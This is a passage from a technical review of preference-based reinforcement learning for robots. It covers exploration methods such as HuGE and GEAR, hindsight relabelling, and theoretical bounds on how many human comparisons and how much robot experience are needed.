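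PEBBLE's practice stage can prevent this kind of mistake because it doesn't depend on the reward models and may produce a clip of the handle before they have learned how to score it. UBP2 can also help. Even if its reward models all give the handle a low score, its dynamics models have no data on the drawer moving, so their predictions of what pulling the handle would do are likely to differ. That difference encourages the robot to try it.

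Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that neural ensembles are not guaranteed to measure uncertainty accurately. When they reversed the bonus after training, so that the robot avoided uncertain actions, its score for opening a drawer fell from 77.7 to 30.8. They suspect that the ensemble's uncertainty is useful for exploration but a poor measure of risk.

### Answers the policy can't use yet

Exploration can also produce questions about behaviour the robot has no immediate use for. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that is learning to grasp blocks while its questions are about avoiding harm to people. The answers may improve the reward model overall, but the robot still hasn't learned to grasp a block.

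The problem appeared in a test with a simulated robot that had to cross a square to reach a goal. Both random selection and ensemble disagreement often picked old clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. Choosing only recent clips improved performance a lot. On simulated walking and running tasks, performance fell when the program drew 20% or 50% of its questions from the robot's entire history instead of its latest attempts.

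This objection applies more to requesting feedback on old clips than to exploring. An exploration bonus leads the current policy to visit states where the learned reward is uncertain, so recent clips include those states. Hu and colleagues expect their method to work alongside better exploration.

UBP2 is harder to explain, because it searches the robot's entire memory for questions, yet removing its rule for choosing them lowered the average score from 76.1 to 69.3. One possible explanation is that UBP2 favours old clips with high predicted reward, whereas the old clips in Hu and colleagues' test were chosen at random. Hu and colleagues' method also did less well in Ni and colleagues' comparison, where it reached 90% success on locking a door but averaged 53% over the six tasks, the same as PEBBLE.

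### Simulated teachers

All of these designs are still open to the objection that their main tests involved no people. In the Meta-World comparisons, a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. PEBBLE also used answers from its own developers, but only in small trials.

Wrong answers could be especially harmful when they decide where the robot explores, because they can send it to the wrong place. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong on two tasks, success rates with SENIOR's choice of questions fell sharply. Clips with distinct motion might help people make fewer mistakes, but the researchers did not test this. PEBBLE's practice stage uses no answers, so wrong ones can't affect it, but they can affect the reward model that follows.

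Christiano and colleagues compared real and simulated teachers on simulated robot tasks and found that human answers were usually between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones. If human answers were half as useful for SENIOR, it would need 500 of them for the door lock instead of 250 simulated ones.

People can also help a robot explore in ways that a simulated teacher does not. In the racing game Enduro, a program that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has trouble learning from the true score. Christiano's contractors tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking. A program trained on their answers did better than the same algorithm trained on the true score.

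## Using comparisons only to choose where to explore

In most preference-based methods, a wrong answer can send the robot to the wrong place and also distorts the reward that the policy learns to maximise. In 2023, Torne and colleagues introduced Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), which uses people's comparisons only to decide where the robot explores. The policy learns instead from the robot's own experience. In MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, Torne says that a robot trained directly on a learned reward would "take the reward function too seriously".

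### A task with 20 choices

Suppose a task requires 20 two-way choices in a row, and one wrong choice ruins the attempt. A robot that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million attempts, so it would learn almost nothing from success labels.

Suppose the robot can return to the best state it has reached. It tries both options for the first choice and shows the two resulting states to a person, who says which is nearer the goal. The robot returns to that state, tries both options for the second choice and asks again. After 20 correct comparisons, it knows the whole path. No method could identify the path from fewer yes-or-no answers alone, because picking one path out of a million takes 20 bits. The robot also makes only 40 trips instead of about a million attempts.

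This requires a person who can tell from the two states which choice was right, and a robot that can find its way back. If each step of the return trip goes right 95% of the time, the robot reaches the 20th choice on only 38% of its trips. If the person is right 90% of the time, the chance that all 20 answers are correct is 12%, so a robot that always continues from the state that won the latest comparison will probably end up on a wrong path. HuGE therefore sometimes returns to states that look less promising.

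*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced the strategy of remembering a promising state, returning to it and exploring from there. That method favoured states the robot had seldom visited, so it explored in every direction. Torne and colleagues illustrate the problem with a floor plan of nine rooms, in which the robot starts in the middle room and the goal is in the room above. Exploring rarely visited states took the robot through every room before it reached the goal, while HuGE got it there much faster.

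### How HuGE works

HuGE repeats these steps:

1. A person sees two states that the robot has reached and says which is closer to the goal.
2. The program fits a neural network that estimates each state's distance from the goal.
3. The program picks a state the robot has already reached, usually one with a low estimated distance. Torne and colleagues call this state a breadcrumb.
4. The robot starts a new attempt and uses its current policy to return to the breadcrumb. It stops when it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time.
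5. The robot takes random actions from there, which may lead to new states.
6. The program trains the policy on the recorded attempts, without using the person's answers.

The sign of the score in step 2 is easy to get wrong. Torne and colleagues describe the score as a distance, but anyone who reads the ">" in their formula as "preferred" will conclude that closer states get higher scores. With that reading, their rule for choosing breadcrumbs would send the robot to the worst states. The follow-up paper, *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023), uses a clearer convention. The distance *d*(*s*, *g*) from state *s* to goal *g* is lower for closer states, so −*d* replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry model.

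The program then picks state *s* as the breadcrumb with probability

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha\, d(s,g)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha\, d(s',g)}}$$

where the sum covers all the states reached so far. The number α sets how far the program trusts the estimated distances. For four states in the drawer task, the probabilities might be:

| State | Estimated distance | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
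| Drawer slightly open | 0 | 25% | 64% | 95% |
| Hand gripping the handle | 1 | 25% | 24% | 5% |
| Hand beside the handle | 2 | 25% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Hand above the table | 3 | 25% | 3% | 0.01% |

A low α protects the robot from wrong answers, but the robot then wastes time on poor states, especially when there are many of them. If it has recorded 10 states with the drawer slightly open and 10,000 with its hand above the table, it returns to one of the drawer states only 2% of the time at α = 1, but 89% of the time at α = 3.

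The random actions in step 5 are essential. When Torne and colleagues left them out in an earlier version, the method failed. Without them, the robot could find new states only through the randomness in its policy, which shrank as the policy became more certain.

### Learning from failed attempts

In step 6, HuGE uses *hindsight relabelling*, which treats whatever the robot reached as if it had been the goal. Suppose the robot tries to open the drawer but only manages to grip the handle. The attempt is a failure at opening the drawer, but it is also a successful demonstration of gripping the handle. The program therefore records the actions under that goal and trains the policy to imitate them:

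$$\max_\pi \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g')$$

Here *g*′ is a state that the robot reached later in the same attempt. Every later state can serve as a goal, so an attempt with 50 actions provides up to 1,275 training examples. The policy π takes the goal as an input, so one network can learn to reach many states. After training, the robot gets the real goal as its input.

Hindsight relabelling can work without human feedback, but it often fails to explore. In the nine-room floor plan, a robot that used it alone learned to reach nearby states and then walked into the wall between itself and the goal. Comparisons help by guiding the robot to states where it can learn something new.

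The program also deletes steps in which nothing changes, such as pushing against a wall, because the policy would otherwise imitate them and get stuck. Without these deletions, the robot still reached its goal in the earlier version's tests, but learned much more slowly.

A few demonstrations can speed up both parts of the method. The policy imitates them, and the distance network treats each state in a demonstration as closer to the goal than the states before it. A demonstration with 50 states provides 1,225 of these comparisons without the person having to answer any questions.

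### Results in simulation

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks. Two involved navigating rooms or a maze. The others were pushing a puck around walls, opening three parts of a kitchen in order, stacking three blocks and building a small castle from four pieces. A program compared the states using a distance measure the researchers wrote by hand. The table shows the distance from the goal at the end of training, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

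| Task | HuGE | Relabelling alone | Reward learned from comparisons | States picked directly | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Puck | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 11.28 | 2.84 |
| Blocks | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Castle | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.63 | 12.75 |

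HuGE got closest to the goal on every task except the maze. The robot in the last column learned by reinforcement learning from the same hand-written distance that the simulated teacher used. It solved the maze but made almost no progress with the blocks or the castle. The same information was therefore more useful for choosing where to explore than as a reward.

Some of HuGE's lead over the robots in the third and last columns may come from its more efficient learning algorithm. HuGE used hindsight relabelling, while those robots used PPO, which needs a lot of experience. Comparing HuGE with relabelling alone is a better test of guided exploration, because both methods train the policy in the same way, and that comparison shows a large benefit.

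### Results with people and real robots

For the simulated kitchen, 109 volunteers from 13 countries gave 2,678 answers over the web, each at any time they chose. Thirty answers took under two minutes on average, so all of them took less than three hours of human attention. The robot, which also had five demonstrations, learned faster than it did from simulated answers. It also did better than it did with 1,670 answers from four people. The volunteers' answers were more numerous as well as more varied, so this doesn't show that a larger group is better, but the differences among the volunteers did no obvious harm.

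In another test, people gave 660 answers about the four-room task. HuGE learned to reach the goal using these answers, while a robot that used the same number to learn a reward did not.

Torne and colleagues also trained a small LoCoBot arm directly on two physical tasks, using camera images. It learned to move socks to chosen places from about 130 answers, and to draw the letter U from 150 answers over six hours. The paper gives the training time for the socks as 20 hours in one passage and about 30 in another. At four seconds each, 130 answers take about nine minutes, far less than the robot's training time.

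The drawing task resembles the example of 20 choices. An attempt lasted 12 steps, with five possible actions at each. Only one of the roughly 244 million possible sequences was right. Identifying it takes 28 bits, well below the 150 that the answers could carry. But the robot had already learned something about each task from five demonstrations, and the researchers did not run a comparison without the human answers. The physical tests show that the method is practical, but not how much the answers contributed.

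### Fewer answers or less practice

In an earlier method, Dynamical Distance Learning, a person picks the most promising state directly, and the robot explores from there until the next answer. HuGE's distance network instead generalizes from past answers to states that nobody has judged. In the four-room task, this reduced the number of answers by 40% with feedback every 15 or 100 attempts, and by 59% with feedback every 500. The true savings may be larger, because picking states directly failed in two of four runs with feedback every 100 attempts and in three of four with feedback every 500.

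The network can guide the robot after people stop answering. When Torne and colleagues froze the network partway through training, the robot still reached the last room, but the earlier they froze it, the longer the robot took.

With HuGE, asking more often meant the robot needed fewer steps but more answers in total. Torne and colleagues therefore suggest asking less often in simulation and more often with a physical robot. The number of questions per round mattered less. Five worked about as well as 20 or 100, but one was too few.

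### What happens when people are wrong

Torne and colleagues argue that wrong answers slow HuGE down without biasing its policy. They tested this in the four-room task by adding random errors to the simulated teacher's distances. The errors had a standard deviation of up to 1 unit, and the start was about 1.6 units from the goal. The robot took longer to learn but still succeeded.

With the largest errors, the learned distances had three low points, and only one was at the goal. A robot that used these distances as a reward could settle at either of the other two. HuGE explored around all three and learned to reach each one. When given the real goal as an input, it went there. The earlier version also coped with answers chosen to lead the robot to the second-to-last room.

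The robot can recover in this way because it receives the goal separately, as a state or an image. The comparisons only have to indicate which states are on the way to that goal. HuGE's label counts are therefore hard to compare with those of methods that must learn the goal itself from people's answers.

Recovery also depends on the robot continuing to explore places the answers disfavour. Suppose wrong answers add 10 to the estimated distance of a state the robot must pass through. At α = 1, the program becomes about 22,000 times less likely to choose that state relative to others. The robot may still get there eventually, but that could take longer than anyone is willing to wait. Even with uniform exploration, a robot facing 20 two-way choices may have to search through about a million paths, which makes for a much harder test than four rooms.

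### When relabelling makes a policy worse

Even with perfect answers, a policy trained by imitating past successes may not be the best one. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that hindsight relabelling can make a policy worse, and that repeating it can make the policy worse still.

A simple case shows how. Suppose a robot throws blocks into two bins. A throw to the left lands in the left bin 60% of the time and in the right bin 40% of the time, and a throw to the right does the reverse. The robot already throws towards the bin it wants, so it succeeds 60% of the time, which is the best it can do. It practises equally with both bins and relabels the results. Of the blocks in the left bin, 60% came from throws to the left and 40% came from throws to the right. A policy that imitates these successes will throw left only 60% of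 the time when it wants the left bin. Its success rate becomes

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$$

More data would not help, because the unlucky throws would make up the same share of it. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that relabelling first mixes attempts at different goals, which can hurt, and then favours the actions that worked, which helps. The mixing is most likely to do harm when the robot has many goals, as it does by design in HuGE, and its actions have unpredictable effects.

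*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of successful attempts cannot reduce performance. This is compatible with the earlier result, although the two seem to conflict. In the example, the mixed data have equal numbers of throws in each direction, and 50% of all throws hit the left bin. Imitating the successes raises this to 52%, which is still below the robot's 60% before mixing.

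In the example, the problem disappears if every throw lands where the robot aims it. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* that this kind of learning finds the best policy when each action always has the same effect and, under additional conditions, comes close when effects are nearly predictable. The proofs assume a finite number of states and no errors from neural networks or limited data. HuGE's claim of an unbiased policy is therefore most credible for tasks such as moving a block slowly across a table, and less credible for throwing one.

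Relabelling also discards some information about failures. If the robot reaches for the drawer and knocks over a cup, it learns how to knock over a cup, but not that those actions were unsuitable for opening the drawer. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out this omission and proposes adding the negative feedback to the training.

### Tasks that don't suit HuGE

Keeping people's answers out of the policy's training protects the policy from their mistakes, but it also prevents the policy from learning their preferences. Suppose the robot has opened the drawer both by yanking it and by pulling it gently. Both attempts end with an open drawer, so relabelling treats both as successes. A person may dislike the yanking, but HuGE can't make the policy avoid it. A designer could add a condition to the goal, such as an undamaged handle, but this would only cover effects that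 are visible at the end.

*Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024) describes a method called LOPE, in which people choose between whole trajectories and the preferred ones guide the policy as well as the exploration. In a grid world where the robot had to find a key and open a door, LOPE quickly learned to open the door, while standard methods went a long time without learning even that. LOPE's policy can pick up people's preferences about how a task is done, but also their mistakes.

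HuGE also has trouble when the robot can't undo its actions. In the drawing task, every wrong stroke stayed on the board and made the rest of the attempt much less useful, so Torne and colleagues had to limit the random actions and expand the explored area slowly. The robot could erase the board before its next attempt, but if random actions break a drawer handle, the robot may have to wait for someone to repair it before trying again.

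### Learning without resets

HuGE starts each attempt from the same position, so someone or something has to put everything back. A script erased the drawing board, and a mechanism pulled the socks back to their corners. Balsells and colleagues built GEAR so that a robot could practise by itself. It alternates between trying to reach the goal and trying to return to the start.

Without resets, the most promising state may be out of reach. Suppose the robot has pushed a bowl into a corner and hasn't learned how to get it out. HuGE might select a state with the bowl near the goal, and the robot would repeatedly fail to reach it. GEAR first checks whether the robot's training data contain enough examples of getting from states like its current one to each candidate state. It discards candidates without enough examples, then chooses among the rest by estimated distance from the goal. If none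 remain, the robot acts at random.

In four simulated tasks without resets, GEAR learned much more successfully than HuGE, which often got trapped. GEAR chose a new intermediate goal every five steps, while HuGE gave the robot a whole attempt to reach each one. Even so, the robot reached a larger share of its intermediate goals with GEAR. But the reachability test needed careful tuning, and in one navigation task both stricter and looser thresholds gave worse results.

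Balsells and colleagues then tried two real robots, with paid workers answering questions over the web:

| Task | Answers | People | Time | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot crossing a living room | 453 | 40 | 8 hours | About 10 |
| Franka arm pushing a bowl | 200 | 22 | 1 hour | About 10 |

Both robots learned their tasks. The researchers paid 50 cents for every 12 questions, so 453 answers would cost about $19. In a simulated version with human feedback, workers without special training taught the robot about as well as experts did.

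The arm still needed someone to nudge the object out of a corner about every 30 minutes. Balsells and colleagues also warn that exploration can be unsafe. Their reachability test suits only slow tasks in which objects stay where the robot leaves them, and the camera system that tracked objects needed considerable tuning.

### Later methods

Some newer methods replace the person with a pretrained model. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses one to pick the most promising state to return to from those found so far. *GoalLadder* (2025) is closer to HuGE. It uses a vision-language model to compare pairs of states based on one written instruction, which helps the robot find states ever closer to the goal. GoalLadder nearly matched a robot trained on the true reward. Unlike HuGE, however, it also uses the comparisons to help define the reward, so it relies on more thorough comparisons to limit the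 effect of mistakes.

*CueLearner* (2025) keeps human guidance but uses relative feedback, which is richer than a yes-or-no score and easier to give than a demonstration. This feedback guided exploration successfully with 350 to 500 labels. Matching those results with scores took five to almost ten times as many labels, but a program simulated the human feedback in both cases.

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a learned progress reward with several kinds of human help, including returning the robot to chosen states and guiding its exploration. Success on four real-world tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, and human help improved sample efficiency by a further 50%. Unlike HuGE, this system trains the policy on its progress estimates, so errors in them can affect what the robot learns as well as where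 it explores.

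## How many answers and how much robot experience are needed in theory

An experiment shows how many answers one method needed on one task. Researchers can also prove how that number grows as tasks get harder, given certain assumptions about the robot and the person. They count answers separately from the robot's practice, and the two amounts depend on different things.

### What the bounds promise

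A *sample-complexity bound* gives an amount of data that is enough for the robot to find a nearly optimal policy, one whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. The bound allows a small chance δ of failure, because the data may be unrepresentative by chance. If the best policy opens the drawer in 90% of attempts and ε is 5 percentage points, the robot's policy has to open it in at least 85%. The amount of data usually grows in proportion to 1/ε², so cutting ε to 2.5 points takes four times as much.

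A *regret bound* also covers the learning period. It limits the total reward the robot loses over *T* rounds, compared with using the best policy from the start. If the limit is 10√*T*, the robot loses at most 100 over 100 rounds, an average of 1 per round. Over 10,000 rounds it loses at most 1,000, an average of 0.1 per round. Regret matters for a robot such as an exoskeleton because the wearer has to walk with every bad gait it tries.

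Both kinds of bound apply to the hardest problem that fits the assumptions, and they usually leave out constant factors and logarithms. They can show that doubling the number of features quadruples the number of answers needed, but not whether a particular drawer task needs 100 answers or 10,000. In the bounds below, *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in an attempt and *d* the number of features in the reward.

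### Comparisons against numerical rewards

A comparison carries less information than a numerical reward, so learning from comparisons ought to be harder. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, gave one of the first regret bounds for it. In each round the robot runs two policies, and a person picks the better trajectory according to the Bradley–Terry model. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, which can describe the trajectory as a whole, such as how smooth it was overall. If the robot already knows what its actions do, its regret grows no faster than *SHd*√*T*. If it has to learn this too, the bound is

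$$(\sqrt{d} + H^2 + S)\sqrt{dT} + \sqrt{SATH}$$

In both cases the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But the person has to answer a question in every round, even when the robot is only learning how the drawer moves. The method also relies on a search over policies. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes this search as computationally intractable even when there are few enough states to list.

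Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that the person need not answer in every round. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They take an ordinary algorithm that expects numerical rewards and put a program between it and the person:

1. The robot makes one random attempt, which serves as a reference. The program starts with a set of candidate reward functions.
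2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new attempt, the program checks whether the remaining candidates roughly agree on how much better or worse it is than the reference.
3. If they agree, the program returns that number without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, the person compares the attempt with the reference many times. The program converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and discards candidates that fit the results badly.

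Wang and colleagues prove that the robot then needs no more experience than the original algorithm would need with true numerical rewards. The number of answers depends on how complicated the reward function might be and how accurately the algorithm needs to know it, and does not grow with the amount of experience.

This result assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards. It also assumes that a person's answers to a repeated question are independent, which is unlikely if they remember their first answer. The program must also know the exact curve that links reward differences to choices. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve could be either of two shapes, comparisons may not be enough to determine the best policy. The same is true if people never make mistakes. In the stuck drawer example, error-free choices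 could not show whether a risky tug was worthwhile.

### Why strong preferences make the bounds worse

Step 4 of that method works poorly when the person nearly always chooses the same way, because mistakes are then too rare to show how much better one attempt is than the other.

Theorists measure this difficulty with κ, the inverse slope of the logistic curve. For a difference in reward of *x*,

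$$\kappa(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma'(x)} = 2 + e^{x} + e^{-x}$$

where σ′ is the slope. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about κ/0.1² answers to the same question:

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | κ | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

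The bounds use the value of κ for the largest possible difference in total reward between two attempts. Long attempts make the bounds worse, because rewards added up over many steps can differ by a lot. A very reliable person also makes them worse, because doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every reward. The person's answers still show clearly which attempt is better, but the proofs require the robot to learn how much better it is.

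When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues put the cost of Wang's method at about κ²*d*³/ε² answers. Their own method needs about κ*d*³/ε². If κ is 150, that is 150 times fewer, leaving constants aside. The improvement comes partly from a tighter limit on how far the fitted weights can be from the true ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The program fits the reward weights to the answers so far.
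2. It draws random weights from a bell-shaped distribution, which is wider in directions that the answers have not settled.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm finds a good policy for those weights.
4. The person compares an attempt by this policy with one by the previous policy.

To limit regret, the program centres the distribution on the fitted weights, a form of Thompson sampling. For the result about the final policy, it centres the distribution on zero, so the robot explores without trying to do well in the meantime.

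A second version groups the questions into batches. The robot collects pairs of attempts until they would add enough new information, and the program then picks pairs that differ in ways earlier questions have not tested. This selection uses *experimental design*, a branch of statistics about choosing what to measure. Several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time. The number of batches grows only with *d* and the logarithm of *T*, so going from 1,000 rounds to a million roughly doubles the number of batches.

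In the worst case, choosing pairs this way cannot save many answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that any method whose regret grows with √*T* may need a number of answers proportional to *T*. When they tested their method on a simulated cart balancing a pole, the version with experimental design performed best and asked far fewer questions, but a program rather than a person gave the answers. The method also runs a whole reinforcement learning algorithm in every round, which would be very slow on a physical arm.

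*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) shows, with an algorithm designed for language models, that the exponential growth with the size of the rewards can be avoided, contrary to what earlier researchers had conjectured. This makes sense because a robot looking for the best way to open a drawer needs to rank the good pulls, but doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a crash is than a smooth pull. The good pulls have similar rewards, and κ is small when rewards are close together.

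### Exploring first and asking later

PEBBLE's robot practises before anyone answers a question. Theorists have proved that a more thorough version of this practice can reduce the number of answers needed. In that version, the robot explores without any reward until it can predict what its actions do, and the program chooses its questions only afterwards.

Kong and Yang (2022), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, study this with the simplest kind of answer. A person looks at one action in one state and says whether it is good or bad. Every action is truly one or the other, and the person is right with a probability above ½ + Δ. The method works like this:

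1. The robot practises with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried in a given state.
2. The program looks through the recorded states and actions for the one that would be most informative. It considers models of the person that nearly agree on the questions chosen so far, and picks the action on which they disagree most. It repeats this until the list is long enough.
3. The person labels everything on the list.
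4. The program fits a model to the labels and counts an action as good if the model gives it more than a 50% chance of a "good" label.
5. The program plans a policy from the recorded practice, without using the robot again.

The number of answers is at most about *H* × dim²/Δ², where dim measures how complicated the person's pattern of answers could be. For a model based on a weighted sum of features, dim grows in proportion to *d*. If the person is right at least 80% of the time, Δ is 0.3. At 60%, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is nine times as high.

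This bound does not contain ε, because once the program has correctly sorted every relevant action into good or bad, it has the exact reward, and a more precise policy only takes more practice. It doesn't contain κ either, because the program never has to estimate how much better one action is than another. But Δ has to hold for every action. If the person can't judge one kind of action, such as a grip that slowly cracks the handle, Δ is close to zero and the bound is useless.

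In a small simulation, the method needed about 70 answers to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when the program did not choose its questions. With Δ = 0.05, it got within 0.01 after about 2,000 steps of practice and 150 answers. If each answer had only a 55% chance of being right, 150 answers would carry about 1 bit of information in total, so most were probably more reliable than that minimum.

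Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for comparisons of whole trajectories:

1. The robot explores and builds a model of what its actions do.
2. The program uses the model to predict the average features of each policy. It then picks the pair of policies that differ most in ways the earlier pairs have not covered, and repeats this for as many questions as it plans to ask.
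3. The robot runs both policies in each pair once and records the trajectories.
4. People compare the trajectories in each pair.
5. The program fits the reward weights to their answers and finds the best policy under those weights.

In step 2, if *x* lists the differences in features between two policies, the pair's score is

$$\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$$

The matrix Σ records the directions that earlier pairs have covered. Suppose it starts as the identity matrix and the program has already picked eight pairs that differ only in speed, by one unit. Another such pair scores 1/3, while a pair that differs only in roughness, by one unit, scores 1, so the program picks the roughness pair next. No answers are needed up to this point, so the person can give all the answers in one sitting, and the same recordings can be reused to teach other tasks.

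For a finite set of states, the method needs about

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ answers} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{S^2 A d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ pairs of trajectories}$$

Zhan and colleagues calculate that the method from *Dueling RL* needs the second amount of both answers and robot experience. Asking later therefore requires fewer answers and no more experience. Doubling the number of states in the robot's world quadruples the exploration term but doesn't change the number of answers needed when asking later.

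The formula printed for κ in this paper has 2*x* in the exponents instead of *x*, which would give about 22,000 for a difference of 5. The paper's definition, the inverse slope, gives 150. Even 150 has a large effect, because κ is squared. With ten features and κ = 150, κ²*d*² is 2.25 million, while Schlaginhaufen's κ*d*³ is 150,000. When κ is close to its minimum of 4, κ²*d*² is smaller, at about 1,600 compared with 4,000.

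Zhan and colleagues suggest reducing κ by asking the person which of two actions is better in a given state, assuming that the robot behaves perfectly afterwards. If the robot can recover from most mistakes, one action makes only a small difference, and κ stays small even when whole trajectories differ greatly. But the person has to judge what a perfect robot would do next, which is hard on an unfamiliar task.

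| Method | Answers grow with | Robot experience grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Complexity of the reward, κ² and the precision required | Whatever the chosen learning algorithm needs |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | *d*³, κ and 1/ε² | One full run of a learning algorithm per round |
| Kong and Yang | *H*, complexity of the answers squared and 1/Δ² | States, actions, *H*⁴ and 1/ε² |
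| Zhan and colleagues | *d*², κ² and 1/ε² | States squared, actions, *d* and 1/ε², plus two attempts per question |

### Coverage and a room the robot never enters

Exploration matters in all these methods because answers about one place may give no information about another. Suppose a robot has recordings only from a kitchen, where fetching a cup is worth 1. A cup in the pantry next door is worth either 2 or 0. The difference in reward between any two kitchen recordings is the same in both cases, so the pantry cup's value doesn't affect the probability of any answer. Even ten million comparisons of kitchen recordings would leave the robot as unsure about the pantry as it was at the start. Whether it goes to the pantry or stays in the kitchen, it may get 1 unit less reward than it could have.

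Theorists measure coverage with a *concentrability coefficient*. Let μ be the policy that collected the data and π a policy the robot might use, such as the best one. If *d*ₕ(*s*, *a*) is the chance that a policy is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *h*, the coefficient is

$$C(\pi,\mu) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

A coefficient of 1 means that everything π does appears in the data at least as often as π does it. In the example, the policy that fetches the pantry cup has an infinite coefficient because the data never include the pantry.

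If 1% of the recordings went into the pantry, the coefficient would be 100. Two random recordings would then come from different rooms about 2% of the time, so 1,000 random comparisons would include about 20 that help estimate the value of the pantry cup. A program that chose its questions could ask those 20 directly. Active selection can therefore make up for having few recordings of a place, but not for having none.

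The example also assumes that the robot can't use what it learns in one room to predict rewards in the other. If the reward depends only on the colour of the cup, and the kitchen has cups of the same colours, the robot can work out the pantry cup's reward without going there. For the same reason, in proofs that assume the reward depends on a few features, the robot doesn't have to ask about every state.

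### When one label per trajectory is enough

Learning from a label for a whole trajectory seems to require much better coverage than learning from a reward for every step. In the earlier example of 20 two-way choices, a random policy takes each correct action half the time, so the coefficient for single actions is 2 if the state doesn't depend on earlier choices. But it produces the whole correct sequence only about once in a million attempts, so the coefficient for whole trajectories would be about a million.

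Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the smaller coefficient is the one that matters when the robot learns from a fixed set of recordings. They assume that each recording comes with its total reward and that the true reward function is one of *N* candidates. The program fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the totals. For *n* recordings, the resulting error in the estimated value of a policy is at most about

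$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log (N/\delta)}{n}}$$

The logarithm of *N* appears here as it did in the minimum number of yes-or-no answers.

Errors in the fitted rewards can cancel out in some recordings and still show up in others. Suppose the program gives 5 units too many for reaching the handle and 5 too few for pulling it. The total is correct for every attempt that does both, but if some recordings reach the handle and then fail to pull it, their totals are 5 units too high. Jia and colleagues generalise this argument. Whenever many recordings pass through the same state, they combine different beginnings with different endings, so errors before and after that state cannot keep cancelling out.

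The result extends to comparisons, with an extra factor of *V*e²ⱽ in the error, where *V* is the largest possible total reward. For *V* = 5, e²ⱽ alone is about 22,000. Jia and colleagues consider exponential growth a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. The algorithm that avoids it chooses its own comparisons, but here the robot has to use the recordings it is given.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, present a method that learns from one label per trajectory. It needs about *H*⁴*C*/ε² recordings, and they prove that no method can improve on the *H*⁴/ε² part. With a reward for every step, the known minimum is *H*³/ε². For an attempt of 50 steps, a single label could therefore mean 50 times as many recordings. But labelling every step of *H*³ recordings takes *H*⁴ labels, so whole-trajectory labels require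 more robot experience but not necessarily more human answers. With comparisons, the number of recordings depends on *H* and *C* in the same way, apart from factors that depend on the preference model.

These results assume that the total is a sum over the steps. Ren and Xie also study tasks where an attempt counts as a success only if every step is right. They prove that the number of recordings may then have to grow as 2ᴴ, even when *C* is at most 2 and every action has a predictable effect. For 20 steps, their formula requires at least 262,144 recordings to bring the average shortfall below one-eighth of the reward for success. If each label instead gave the number of correct steps, every recording would provide some information.

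The coefficient *C* is low in this proof only because the state does not record earlier mistakes. If it did, the state "everything right so far" would be about as rare as a complete success, and *C* would be very large. So for a robot that has to finish every stage of a task, a low coefficient is reassuring only if the state records whether the earlier stages worked.

A robot that can still practise must also find informative trajectories. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that explores using only whole-trajectory rewards. It also proves that some problems are fundamentally harder with these rewards than with a reward for every step.

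### From the proofs to physical robots

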